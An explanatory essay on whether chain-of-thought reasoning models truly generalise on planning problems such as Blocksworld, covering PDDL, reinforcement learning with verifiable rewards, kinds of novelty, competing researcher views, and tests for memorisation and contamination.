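# Whether chain-of-thought reasoning models generalise to new planning problems, and how to tell reasoning from pattern completion

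## Planning problems, reasoning models and kinds of novelty

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, mostly through reinforcement learning, to write out its working at length before answering. The first widely known reasoning models appeared in late 2024 and soon outscored earlier language models in competition mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about what those scores mean. Training exposes a model to a huge number of published problems and solutions, so it may reach a correct answer by pattern completion, which means matching the question to a solution, or a template for one, in the training text. It may also get there by working through steps that no training text laid out. Planning problems are convenient for telling the two apart because anyone can generate new ones in bulk and a program can check each answer.

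Assessments of whether language models can plan changed considerably between 2022 and 2025. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, assembled an early benchmark of planning problems for language models and concluded that the models' limited success was more likely due to pattern matching than to reasoning. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested newer models on far larger problems and concluded that frontier models do rival such planners. Understanding this disagreement requires some vocabulary from automated planning and from the training of language models.

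### Planning problems and plans

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a set of actions with stated conditions and effects, and a goal. In the classical form a state is a set of facts, and any fact outside the set counts as false. Each action $a$ comes with three sets of facts: its preconditions $\mathrm{pre}(a)$, which must hold before the action can happen, its add effects $\mathrm{add}(a)$, which become true, and its delete effects $\mathrm{del}(a)$, which become false. An action is possible in state $s$ only if $\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and it then leads to the state

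$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

A plan is a sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that can be carried out in order from the starting state and leads to a state containing every goal fact.

The standard example of a planning problem is Blocksworld. Blocks stand on a table, singly or in stacks, and a hand moves them one at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, unstack one from another block, or stack one on another block. It can lift only a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top of it.

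Researchers write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation that Drew McDermott and colleagues devised in 1998 for a planning competition. A PDDL problem comes in two files. One describes the domain, that is, the rules that all Blocksworld problems share. The other describes an instance: these particular blocks, this start, this goal. Here is the unstacking action, following the domain file *4 Op-blocks world* but with more telling variable names:

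```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?top ?under)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?top) (on ?top ?under))
  :effect (and (not (handempty)) (not (clear ?top))
               (not (on ?top ?under))
               (clear ?under) (holding ?top)))
```

The words with question marks are variables that any block can fill, and the effects marked "not" are the delete effects.

Now take three blocks. C sits on A, and B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Written as facts, the starting state is on(C, A), ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(B), clear(C) and handempty. Picking up A is impossible, because clear(A) is missing. Unstacking C from A is possible, since all three of its preconditions are in the set. The action removes those three facts and adds holding(C) and clear(A). Five more actions complete the plan:

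| Step | Action | Stacks afterwards, bottom block first | In the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | A–C, B | nothing |
| 1 | unstack C from A | A, B | C |
| 2 | put down C | A, B, C | nothing |
| 3 | pick up B | A, C | B |
| 4 | stack B on C | A, C–B | nothing |
| 5 | pick up A | C–B | A |
| 6 | stack A on B | C–B–A | nothing |

A program can check a plan mechanically. It starts from the initial facts, tests each action's preconditions, applies its effects and checks at the end whether the goal holds. One illegal action makes the whole plan invalid, however sensible the rest may look. *VAL*, by Howey, Long and Fox, describes the checker that both PlanBench and Corrêa and colleagues use. It was first used in the third International Planning Competition.

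Finding a plan is harder than checking one, and this small instance shows why. Planning researchers call it the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who described it in his doctoral research. Its goal has two halves, and the obvious approach of finishing one before starting the other can make the plan longer. If the hand clears C away and immediately puts A on B, B is stuck under A and cannot go onto C. The hand then has to take A off again, and the repaired plan takes ten actions.

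Those ten actions still form a valid plan. Whether they count as a success depends on the task. Most tests of language models accept any valid plan, which the field calls satisficing planning. Optimal planning requires a plan of the lowest possible cost, usually the fewest actions. Valmeekam and colleagues give an example from GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023. A red block was on a blue one, a yellow block was on an orange one, and the goal was to have orange on red. Four actions suffice. GPT-4's plan was valid but not optimal, because it used two more actions to take red off blue and put it on the table.

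GPT-4's detour follows a well-known recipe, which is to put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. The recipe solves any ordinary Blocksworld problem without search, in at most four actions per block, as long as the solver keeps track of where the blocks are. Corrêa and colleagues often found the same strategy in the written reasoning of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from early 2026. There is no recipe this simple for finding shortest plans, and Corrêa and colleagues describe optimal planning as fundamentally harder. A valid plan for a large Blocksworld problem is therefore good evidence that a model kept careful track of the blocks, but weaker evidence that it searched.

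### What a classical planner does

A classical planner is a program that takes a domain and an instance in PDDL and searches for a plan. *Planning with PDDL*, a set of course notes from Brown University (Ewing and Greenwald, 2026), explains that every possible state becomes a point in a network, and every possible action becomes a link from one state to the next. The network grows quickly with the number of objects. Three blocks can be arranged on a table in 13 ways, and ten blocks in almost 59 million. Planners therefore rely on heuristics, which are quick estimates of how far a state is from the goal, and explore the states with promising estimates first.

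One common heuristic ignores all delete effects. In the worked instance, the hand would still count as empty however many blocks it held, and B would still count as clear while the hand held it. Under these relaxed rules, five actions reach the goal (unstack C, pick up A, pick up B, stack B on C, stack A on B), while the real problem takes six. The relaxed plan wouldn't work, but its length is a fair estimate of the number of actions remaining, and the planner can compute such an estimate quickly for each state it reaches.

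A planner would do exactly the same work if "block" and "stack" were replaced with nonsense words throughout both files, because it doesn't use the meanings of names. Planners also come with guarantees that language models lack. A sound planner returns only valid plans, and a complete one finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. With the half hour and 8 GiB of memory that Corrêa and colleagues allowed per problem, even prize-winning planners left many of the larger problems unsolved.

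### From base model to reasoning model

A language model works differently. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text $t_1, \dots, t_N$ is a product of one-step predictions, $\prod_i p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$. Training on a vast collection of text adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens that came next in that text receive higher probabilities. This produces a base model, whose training objective has no terms for states, goals or valid plans. Given a Blocksworld problem, a base model generates text that is likely to follow such a problem, which may not be a valid plan.

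A chain of thought is the text that a model writes between the question and its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that prompting large models to write one can make them much more accurate. One of their questions concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when its worked example gave only the answer. When the example also showed the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On a benchmark of such word problems, including steps in a handful of worked examples more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models tested. Models much below 100 billion parameters gained nothing and tended to write fluent but illogical steps.

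In the 2022 models that Wei and colleagues tested, the benefit of chain of thought depended on meaningful steps that came before the answer. To check whether the extra text helped only by giving the model more computation before it answered, they had a model print a row of dots in place of the steps. Accuracy stayed about the same as without any chain of thought. The same happened when the steps came after the answer. In planning, earlier steps might help because once the text records that C is on the table and A is clear, every later prediction can draw on that record.

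Wei and colleagues used examples to elicit the steps without changing the model, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes the model's parameters. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the training process. The model generates several candidate solutions to a question, and a program called the verifier gives each correct solution a reward of 1 and each incorrect one a reward of 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make solutions like the rewarded ones more probable and the others less so, and the process repeats with further questions. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, gets its rewards from a second model that predicts people's preferences. A verifier doesn't need this second model, but it works only where a program can check whether an answer is correct, as in mathematics, code or planning.

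OpenAI's o1 brought the approach to public notice. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024), reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to "think" on each question. OpenAI gave little detail of the method and showed users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the original.

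The details came from China a few months later. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, that went straight from base model to reinforcement learning. For each question the model generated 16 answers. A correct final answer earned a reward, as did putting the reasoning and the answer between the prescribed markers. The algorithm then compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with those of its group:

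$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

Training makes an answer more probable when its $A_i$ is positive and less probable when it is negative. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and we ignore the format reward, each correct answer has an $A_i$ of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the question provides no training signal. The model has to happen to produce a correct answer before training can reinforce it, which is one reason for the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new skills.

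Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the same olympiad qualifier rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer on their own, and some began to include passages that stop, often at the word "wait", and go back over an earlier step. Its output was also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began training DeepSeek-R1 on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then added further rounds of imitation and reinforcement learning, some of which included rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

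The accuracy reward depends only on the final answer. As *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, the method reinforces any reasoning that ends in a correct answer, whether or not the steps support it. Such a model's chain of thought is usually called a reasoning trace, but the name is not evidence of how the model reached its answer.

*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls training with verifiable rewards the dominant way to turn language models into reasoning models. Planning suits this method well because a plan checker can serve as the verifier. A laboratory could generate a million Blocksworld instances for training, and outsiders would have no easy way of knowing.

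### Six ways for a problem to be new

The claim that a model "generalises" means little unless we know how the test problems differ from the training data. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed more than 400 papers on language models and their predecessors and found no agreement on what good generalisation is or which types of it matter. Even the usual term for unfamiliar test problems, "out-of-distribution", has different meanings in different papers. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) uses it only when both the problem and the way of breaking it down lie outside the training data, while other papers use it when a single symbol is unfamiliar.

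Whether a model appears to generalise can depend on which kind of novelty is tested. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) reports on a small predictor, much simpler than a reasoning model, that ranks candidate outcomes of an action. On problems from its training set, it placed the right candidate in its top five 99.7% of the time. It did so 54.6% of the time on new problems in a familiar domain, where the wrong candidates were also harder to tell from the right one, and 6.6% of the time in unfamiliar domains.

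For planning, six kinds of novelty are worth keeping apart.

The mildest kind of novelty is a new instance, which has the same rules, vocabulary and size but a different start or goal. For example, A might start on B, and the goal might be to have B on A and C on B. With three blocks this is hardly novel, because the 13 possible arrangements allow only 156 pairs of different start and finish, and a training set could easily contain them all. With ten blocks there are quadrillions of pairs.

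Obfuscation gives a problem new names but keeps its structure. In the "Mystery" version of Blocksworld that Valmeekam and colleagues use, picking up becomes "attack", putting down "succumb", stacking "overcome" and unstacking "feast". The worked plan then reads: feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B. Another version uses random strings of characters. Both versions state the rules in full in the prompt but remove any help that everyday knowledge of blocks and hands might give.

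A test of greater length keeps the same rules but requires more steps than any training problem did. *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical problems, trains models on problems up to a set level of complexity and tests them on problems above it. In Blocksworld, one might train on towers of five blocks and test on towers of fifty. But a problem with more blocks doesn't always need more steps. If fifty blocks are on the table and the goal is to put one on top of its neighbour, the description is long but the plan has only two steps. *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (2025) therefore measures this kind of novelty by the complexity of the simplest solution, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) treats the length of the text and the number of reasoning steps separately.

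Sometimes each step in a problem is familiar and only the combination is new. Hupkes and colleagues define compositional generalisation as the ability to systematically recombine learned elements to handle new inputs made from them. Suppose a model has trained on some problems that only require dismantling towers and others that only require building towers from loose blocks. The worked instance above would test this ability because it requires both in one plan.

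A new domain with stated rules is a stronger kind of novelty, because the rules are unfamiliar and the model can learn them only from the prompt. For example, if the table has room for only two stacks, the recipe of putting everything on the table fails, and the worked instance has no solution because C can never reach the table. A classical planner needs only the new domain file to establish this. A language model that had only learned the old recipe would keep producing plans that break the new rule.

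An environment whose rules are not stated is the hardest to prepare for. If the same blocks appeared on a screen with four unlabelled buttons, a player would have to press the buttons to find out that one of them lifts a block, and that it does nothing when another block lies on top. Learning the rules becomes part of the task, and careless experiments may waste moves or spoil the position. Specialised programs can do some of this. *Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* (2014) describes a Blocksworld experiment in which a program followed 1,000 random actions, with 10 of the 209 facts visible at each step, and worked out a set of preconditions and effects consistent with what it had observed.

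Real tests often change several things at once. The renamed problems in Corrêa and colleagues' tests are new instances with random names, and their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. If a model fails such a problem, we can't tell which change caused the failure. Success is also hard to interpret, because when a developer keeps the training data private, outsiders can't confirm that a supposedly new problem was new to the model. Hupkes and colleagues raised this concern about the large models of 2022.

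## Three views of what reasoning models do

This uncertainty about training data allows three accounts of the same results. Some researchers think that reasoning models still complete patterns, only with more steps before the answer. Others think that the models reason in every sense that matters for solving problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, holds that they reason, but only in fields that training has prepared them for.

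All three camps accept the models' achievements. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay based on interviews with researchers who disagree, reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, a leading sceptic, told the magazine that "we are in wondrous times", but he objects to the usual explanation of how the models do it.

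### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati, who spent his career on planning algorithms and co-wrote PlanBench, views a reasoning model as a language model with more specific training and "no extra magic". He finds it implausible that such a model would work through a problem and describe each step before giving the solution. He argues that this would be much harder than guessing the solution, given how language models are trained.

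Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that the model performs "approximate retrieval" across its training data, assembling text that resembles many solutions in that data rather than looking up a stored answer. He places this between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. In his view, the chain of thought fills the context with text that makes a plausible answer more likely. He compares it to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where related words may help but it barely matters which ones.

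A little notation shows where this departs from the ordinary view. Let $q$ be a question, $t$ a chain of thought and $a$ the correct answer. Everyone agrees that, for the kind of chain that training encourages, typically

$$p(a \mid q, t) > p(a \mid q).$$

The dispute is about which properties of $t$ raise the probability. On the ordinary view, a note that block C is now on the table helps because it is true. On Kambhampati's view, it may help because sentences like it tend to come before correct Blocksworld plans, and a false or irrelevant sentence might do nearly as well. His lab reported in 2025 that replacing correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones did not hurt a model's performance on a formal reasoning task.

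The hypothesis could also explain why reasoning models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers during training. According to Kambhampati, a model that has seen enough examples of what the steps look like can assemble a plausible result without learning a general procedure, and a checker can then accept or reject that result. Some systems also run the checker when people use them. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for instance, relies on Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, and Kambhampati gives that kind of ordinary software part of the credit.

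If a model's success depends on examples of steps, it should start to fail on problems that need more steps than the examples contain. Kambhampati calls this limit the "inference horizon". A model trained on Blocksworld solutions of up to twenty actions might do well at twenty and poorly at sixty, although the longer problems need no new idea. A program that had learned the recipe of first putting every block on the table would have no such limit. Kambhampati believes that Apple's 2025 study of long puzzles exposed such a horizon, and that newer models have extended it unevenly, mostly without learning the underlying algorithm.

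The inference horizon gives a firm prediction only if we know where training stopped. Otherwise, whenever a new model solves longer problems, a defender can say that the horizon has moved. Kambhampati doesn't consider his argument conclusive. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed also acknowledged that failures, especially those of smaller open models, may not carry over to the newest commercial ones.

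### Right answers, wrong reasons and wishful names

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that the extra text makes reasoning models more accurate than their predecessors, but she worries that they may be right for the wrong reasons. In one of her studies, models did well on analogy-like visual puzzles by using "surface-level shortcuts". Suppose the intended rule of a puzzle is to keep the largest shape, but a model keeps whichever colour fills the most cells. If the two rules gave the same answer on every puzzle in a test, the model would get a perfect score but could still fail on new puzzles.

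Mitchell grants that this may not always matter. AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, relies on statistical associations that nobody fully understands, and it seems to work. People can accept an opaque method if they can check each result by other means. Otherwise they have to trust the method, and a record of correct answers supports that trust only if whatever produced them will keep working on new cases.

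Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, sets a standard that avoids the word "reasoning". He told Quanta Magazine that people want a system that can apply an algorithm reliably, whatever they call it. A high average score isn't enough to meet this standard. A model that can state the Blocksworld recipe and carry it out with five blocks should also carry it out with fifty, provided it has room to write down the moves.

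Suspicion of the word "reasoning" goes back to Drew McDermott, who later helped to devise PDDL. In his 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", he complained about the habit of giving parts of a program names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". Someone who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed that it understands, when that still needs to be proved. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding.

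Quanta Magazine applies the phrase to "reasoning model", "chain of thought" and "thinking tokens". Kambhampati's group made a similar complaint in a position paper at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, asking researchers to stop describing intermediate tokens as reasoning or thinking. The names may also have a practical drawback. Pradeep Dasigi, who helped to train open reasoning models at the Allen Institute for AI, suggested that researchers may be leaving some opportunities unexplored. If the text matters less than it seems to, there may be better ways to steer a model towards accurate answers than making it write readable steps.

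McDermott's warning applies equally to the sceptics' terms, "retrieval" and "mumbling", which are also names for a process that people can't yet describe. If we call the process by a neutral name such as G0034, the proof of a previously unsolved problem is no more obviously the result of memory than of reasoning.

### Reasoning judged by results

Sébastien Bubeck, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, thinks it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than to argue, as sceptics do, that they can only do it because of one thing or another. When Quanta Magazine asked whether the unit distance proof needed help from outside the chain of thought, such as Lean, he replied that the model reasons as a human would, and that humans don't use Lean when they reason.

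If no checker guided the model towards that proof, one of Kambhampati's explanations doesn't apply to this case. The proof is also hard to explain as retrieval, since no text contained a solution to retrieve. A defender of that explanation would have to say that the model retrieved the pieces and combined them in a new way, which is close to what many people mean by reasoning. The proof is weaker evidence that the model reasons *like a human*. Bubeck invited readers to look at the chain of thought, but OpenAI released only a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with help from another OpenAI model.

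Bubeck also disputes the evidence of failure. He called Apple's results wrong and blamed them on a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, and thought it would be interesting to revisit the experiments. OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores* makes a similar case about a different test, the ARC Prize Foundation's collection of unfamiliar games. OpenAI traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confused play to settings in the harness, one of which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action.

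These are good reasons not to treat a single failure as a permanent limit. But they carry a risk similar to the problem with the inference horizon, because someone can always look for a quirk to explain the next failure. Bubeck's suggestion of repeating the old experiments with new models is the right remedy, since it makes such explanations testable.

Corrêa and colleagues make a more careful case from planning. They note that plans are easy to check, and that planning problems range from trivial to extremely hard and span a variety of domains. Strong performance on such problems, they write, "signals genuine reasoning ability" rather than memory of particular tasks. They therefore treat valid plans as evidence of reasoning, which is a weaker claim than saying that reasoning consists in producing them.

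The length of the plans strengthens their argument. Frontier models found valid plans of more than 200 steps, and a single illegal action would have made a plan invalid. A vague resemblance to familiar solutions wouldn't be enough to produce plans this long, because a model that chose each action correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would complete a 200-step plan only about 13% of the time ($0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$).

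Corrêa and colleagues concede, however, that the models still draw on the meanings of words, since replacing the names with random strings lowered the total score of every model that had solved anything. In some domains Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the original puzzle behind the random names, and its training may have helped it there. Because it also did well in domains it did not recognise, they conclude that the ability is "not reducible to domain recall". They also observe that language models do particularly well in domains with repetitive action patterns, which a pattern completer should find easiest. They leave open why reasoning models have acquired the ability to plan. Someone could accept all their results and still believe that approximate retrieval produced them, although that retrieval would have to be remarkably exact.

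### Reasoning tied to knowledge

The ARC Prize Foundation agrees in part with each side. Its co-founder François Chollet introduced its first benchmark in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents the third benchmark, the collection of games on which OpenAI found its settings at fault. The paper also explains what the Foundation concluded from the first two benchmarks.

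The Foundation agrees with the sceptics about base models. It says that unless these models do extra computation when given a question, they can only memorise and interpolate between patterns in their training data, and they fail at unfamiliar tasks, even elementary ones. But it credits reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3, with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some real ability to adapt to a task unlike those in training.

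According to the Foundation, reasoning models can automate work in a domain if the base model knows enough about it and the domain provides an exact measure of whether an answer is correct. Programming meets both conditions, because training text is full of code and tests show whether a program works. The Foundation concludes that the models' reasoning ability is tied to their knowledge, which it finds strange because it believes human reasoning is not bound in the same way. For example, someone who has never heard of Blocksworld can read the rules and start planning. The Foundation's earlier technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (January 2026), described frontier reasoning as "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage".

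This resembles approximate retrieval, but the two views differ on what a model does in a well-covered domain. Kambhampati expects it to stitch together familiar steps, while the Foundation accepts that it can adapt to a new task. The Foundation adds that training now covers both tasks and ways of reasoning about them, so progress should follow investment, with the earliest gains in domains where companies can afford to assemble the knowledge and build the checkers.

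The same view gives the Foundation a reason to distrust high scores, including those on its own earlier benchmarks. A developer can have a model generate puzzles of a given type and solve them, keep the solutions that a checker approves, and train on the reasoning that led to them. After millions of rounds, almost any test puzzle will closely resemble one in the training data. The Foundation believes that something like this happened to its first two benchmarks, intentionally or not. As evidence, it cites a trace from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of whole numbers and mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours, yet the model wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours the benchmark assigns to those numbers. The trace is good evidence that the model's training data included such puzzles, but it doesn't show that the model solved this one from memory.

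ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games designed so that neither knowledge nor memory would help players. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, avoid resembling existing games, and come with no instructions. Frontier systems scored below 1% in March 2026, as one would expect if the Foundation's view is right.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September OpenAI's newest model had cleared the bar, with an almost perfect score in the more favourable of two harnesses. The Foundation called this "meaningful progress towards generalization" but declined to call the model an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It gave up its expectation that AI systems would continue to need more actions than people to master a new game, but neither repeated nor withdrew the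 claim that reasoning is tied to knowledge. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet described progress as twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI.

The result casts some doubt on the knowledge condition. If the games really demand no special knowledge, the model adapted beyond what its training covered. But outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI had trained it on many similar games, using the method the Foundation had described. The result fits the feedback condition better. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and a level ends when the player wins, so the player finds out whether a solution worked.

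The Foundation's position seemed to change in December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports its view that frontier AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them, and its examples include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Foundation's next benchmark will target what it calls the "invention gap", tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones. Earlier in the year, the Foundation had listed two shortcomings of reasoning models: limited ability in novel domains, and a lack of innovation that overturns existing ways of thinking. The new benchmark addresses only the lack of innovation. This looks like a retreat from the strongest form of the knowledge claim, although the Foundation hasn't described it as one.

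Some sceptics have moved towards a similar position. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026) called the model impressive. He welcomed the fact that it wrote its own symbolic descriptions of the games, an approach he had advocated for nearly a decade. He thought the key unknown was how robust this ability is, and suspected that the model would do best where answers can be verified.

### What is verbal and what is factual

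Part of the dispute is about which achievements should count as reasoning, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on what the models do and how. A hypothetical model could use the table recipe to solve any Blocksworld problem, however large, without ever making a mistake, yet be unable to learn anything else. It would meet Linzen's standard, at least for this one algorithm. It would also fit Quanta Magazine's definition of reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow logically from one another. The Foundation would give it no credit, because it measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

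A similar question arises over what to count as the model. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits OpenAI's software with the near-perfect score. How to divide the credit depends largely on definitions, but what the harness did is a factual question. According to ARC Prize, it preserved the model's own reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, so it served as memory. It would have been doing part of the reasoning if it had tested each move and rejected the bad ones.

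The pattern-completion view also combines two factual claims: that success depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data, and that the content of the written trace has little to do with the answer. Either could be true without the other. A model might generalise very well through computation that its trace doesn't reflect, or it might follow its trace faithfully and still fail at anything unfamiliar. Researchers therefore can't find out how far a model generalises by altering its traces, or show that it relied on its trace by pointing to its success on new problems.

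Researchers can test these factual claims by changing names, length, combinations, rules and traces. Proponents of the three views haven't committed themselves on every point, so some of the predictions below are inferences from their general positions.

| Change | Pattern completion | Reasoning | Reasoning limited by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names, same structure | A large drop, unless the model recognises the familiar problem | A small drop, perhaps with longer traces | A small drop in well-covered domains, a larger one elsewhere |
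| Greater length | A collapse not far beyond the lengths in training | A gradual decline from occasional slips or lack of space | A decline that further training with a checker can postpone |
| New combinations of known steps | Failure unless training contained similar combinations | Success once the model has mastered the steps | Success where knowledge is ample and answers are checkable |
| Unstated rules | Failure unless the environment resembles familiar ones | Success through experiment | Failure without relevant knowledge or clear feedback |
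| Altered traces | The answer often survives false or irrelevant steps | The answer changes when a step it depends on changes | No definite prediction |

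## What a test must rule out before success counts as reasoning

All these predictions are about what a model writes, but the dispute is about how the model produces that text. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), gave a thought experiment to show that a system's output can never strictly settle how the system produced it.

### The lookup machine and its size

Block argued against the Turing Test, in which a machine passes if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it can't tell it from a person. He imagined programmers listing every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which at least one party talks sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge's next sentence, it does the same with the whole conversation so far. The machine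 would answer sensibly whatever the judge typed, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of each reply in advance.

A lookup table for Blocksworld would store a valid plan for every pair of start and goal states. A plan checker would accept every plan it returned.

Block estimated that his machine would have to store around $10^{1500}$ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argued that its size didn't matter because a definition of intelligence fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. That argument works against someone who *defines* intelligence as behaviour, but it matters much less to someone who wants to know what an actual model is doing, since an actual model has to fit into a computer. Stuart Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) calculates how long a test such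 a machine could pass under the laws of physics, and his blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives the answer as a few seconds at most.

The same kind of argument works for planning, and the counting is easier. To arrange $n$ blocks in $k$ stacks, put them in a line in one of $n!$ orders, cut the line at $k-1$ of its $n-1$ gaps, and divide by $k!$ because the order of the stacks on the table makes no difference. The total number of arrangements is

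$$L_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{n!}{k!}\binom{n-1}{k-1}.$$

For three blocks this gives the 13 arrangements mentioned earlier, and for ten it gives 58,941,091. Pairing each start with every different goal makes about $3.5 \times 10^{15}$ problems. Training a model on a hundred billion of them would cover one in 35,000, so stored plans couldn't explain why the model solved most of a fresh random sample.

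This figure overstates the variety, because many of the problems differ only in how the blocks are lettered. A system that ignored the letters would face about a billion different problems, which a large computer could store. With twenty blocks, however, ignoring the letters still leaves more than $10^{22}$ problems.

Counting therefore rules out stored instances, at least for large problems, but not stored methods. Block himself suggested a smaller machine that would combine some stored conversations with a "bag of tricks", like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father". In Blocksworld, first putting every block on the table is such a trick, and it works for every ordinary instance. A template that never fails within a domain is an algorithm for that domain. It is more useful to ask what range of problems the template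 covers than to ask whether a model that applies it is "really" reasoning there, which seems pointless.

Shortcuts, like those Mitchell found in visual puzzles, are harder to defend. Even the length of an answer can be a shortcut. In *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues changed the length of the answer options in a multiple-choice exam but preserved their content. One very small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, scored 60 on the original exam, 89 after one change and 36 after another.

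### Fresh questions and secret ones

The simplest precaution is to generate the test problems after training has ended. This rules out memorised answers but not learned templates, since a generator produces problems of one type and the developer may have trained the model on thousands of similar ones.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school arithmetic problems. They turned 100 of its questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each, with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the variants than on the originals, and the researchers suggested that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data. The strongest models' scores fell only slightly, from 95% to 94.9% for GPT-4o and from 96% to 92.7% for o1-preview, an early release of OpenAI's first reasoning model.

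Even the larger drops turned out to be weak evidence. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models. Fifty variants of one question are not fifty independent observations, because a hard question tends to stay hard when the names change. They therefore used a statistical model that gave each question its own level of difficulty, and found a significant change in only 8 of the 20. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of the remaining cases. This matters because a variant can reveal memorisation only if it is no harder than the original. Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to keep the numbers in a similar range, and they concede that their results would not be significant under a different test proposed by other researchers.

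Testers can also keep the questions secret. This keeps them out of training data, at least until someone sends them to a commercial model. Developers can still train on similar questions, and a model that succeeds on a secret test can be surprisingly weak elsewhere. NuminaMath-7B, a small mathematical model, won a competition in July 2024 by solving 29 of 50 secret olympiad-level problems. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, then gave it a question about a girl's brothers and sisters, which it almost never answered correctly.

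### Alice's brothers and sisters

The puzzle says how many brothers and sisters Alice has, and asks how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is M + 1, because she is also her brother's sister. The published version of the study, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), uses four variants of this question with different small numbers. A system that has understood the problem should do about equally well on all of them, so a large difference in its scores can't be due to difficulty.

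GPT-4 answered each version 60 times. It was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Its average of 48% doesn't show this difference. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, averaged 51%, while many others scored close to zero.

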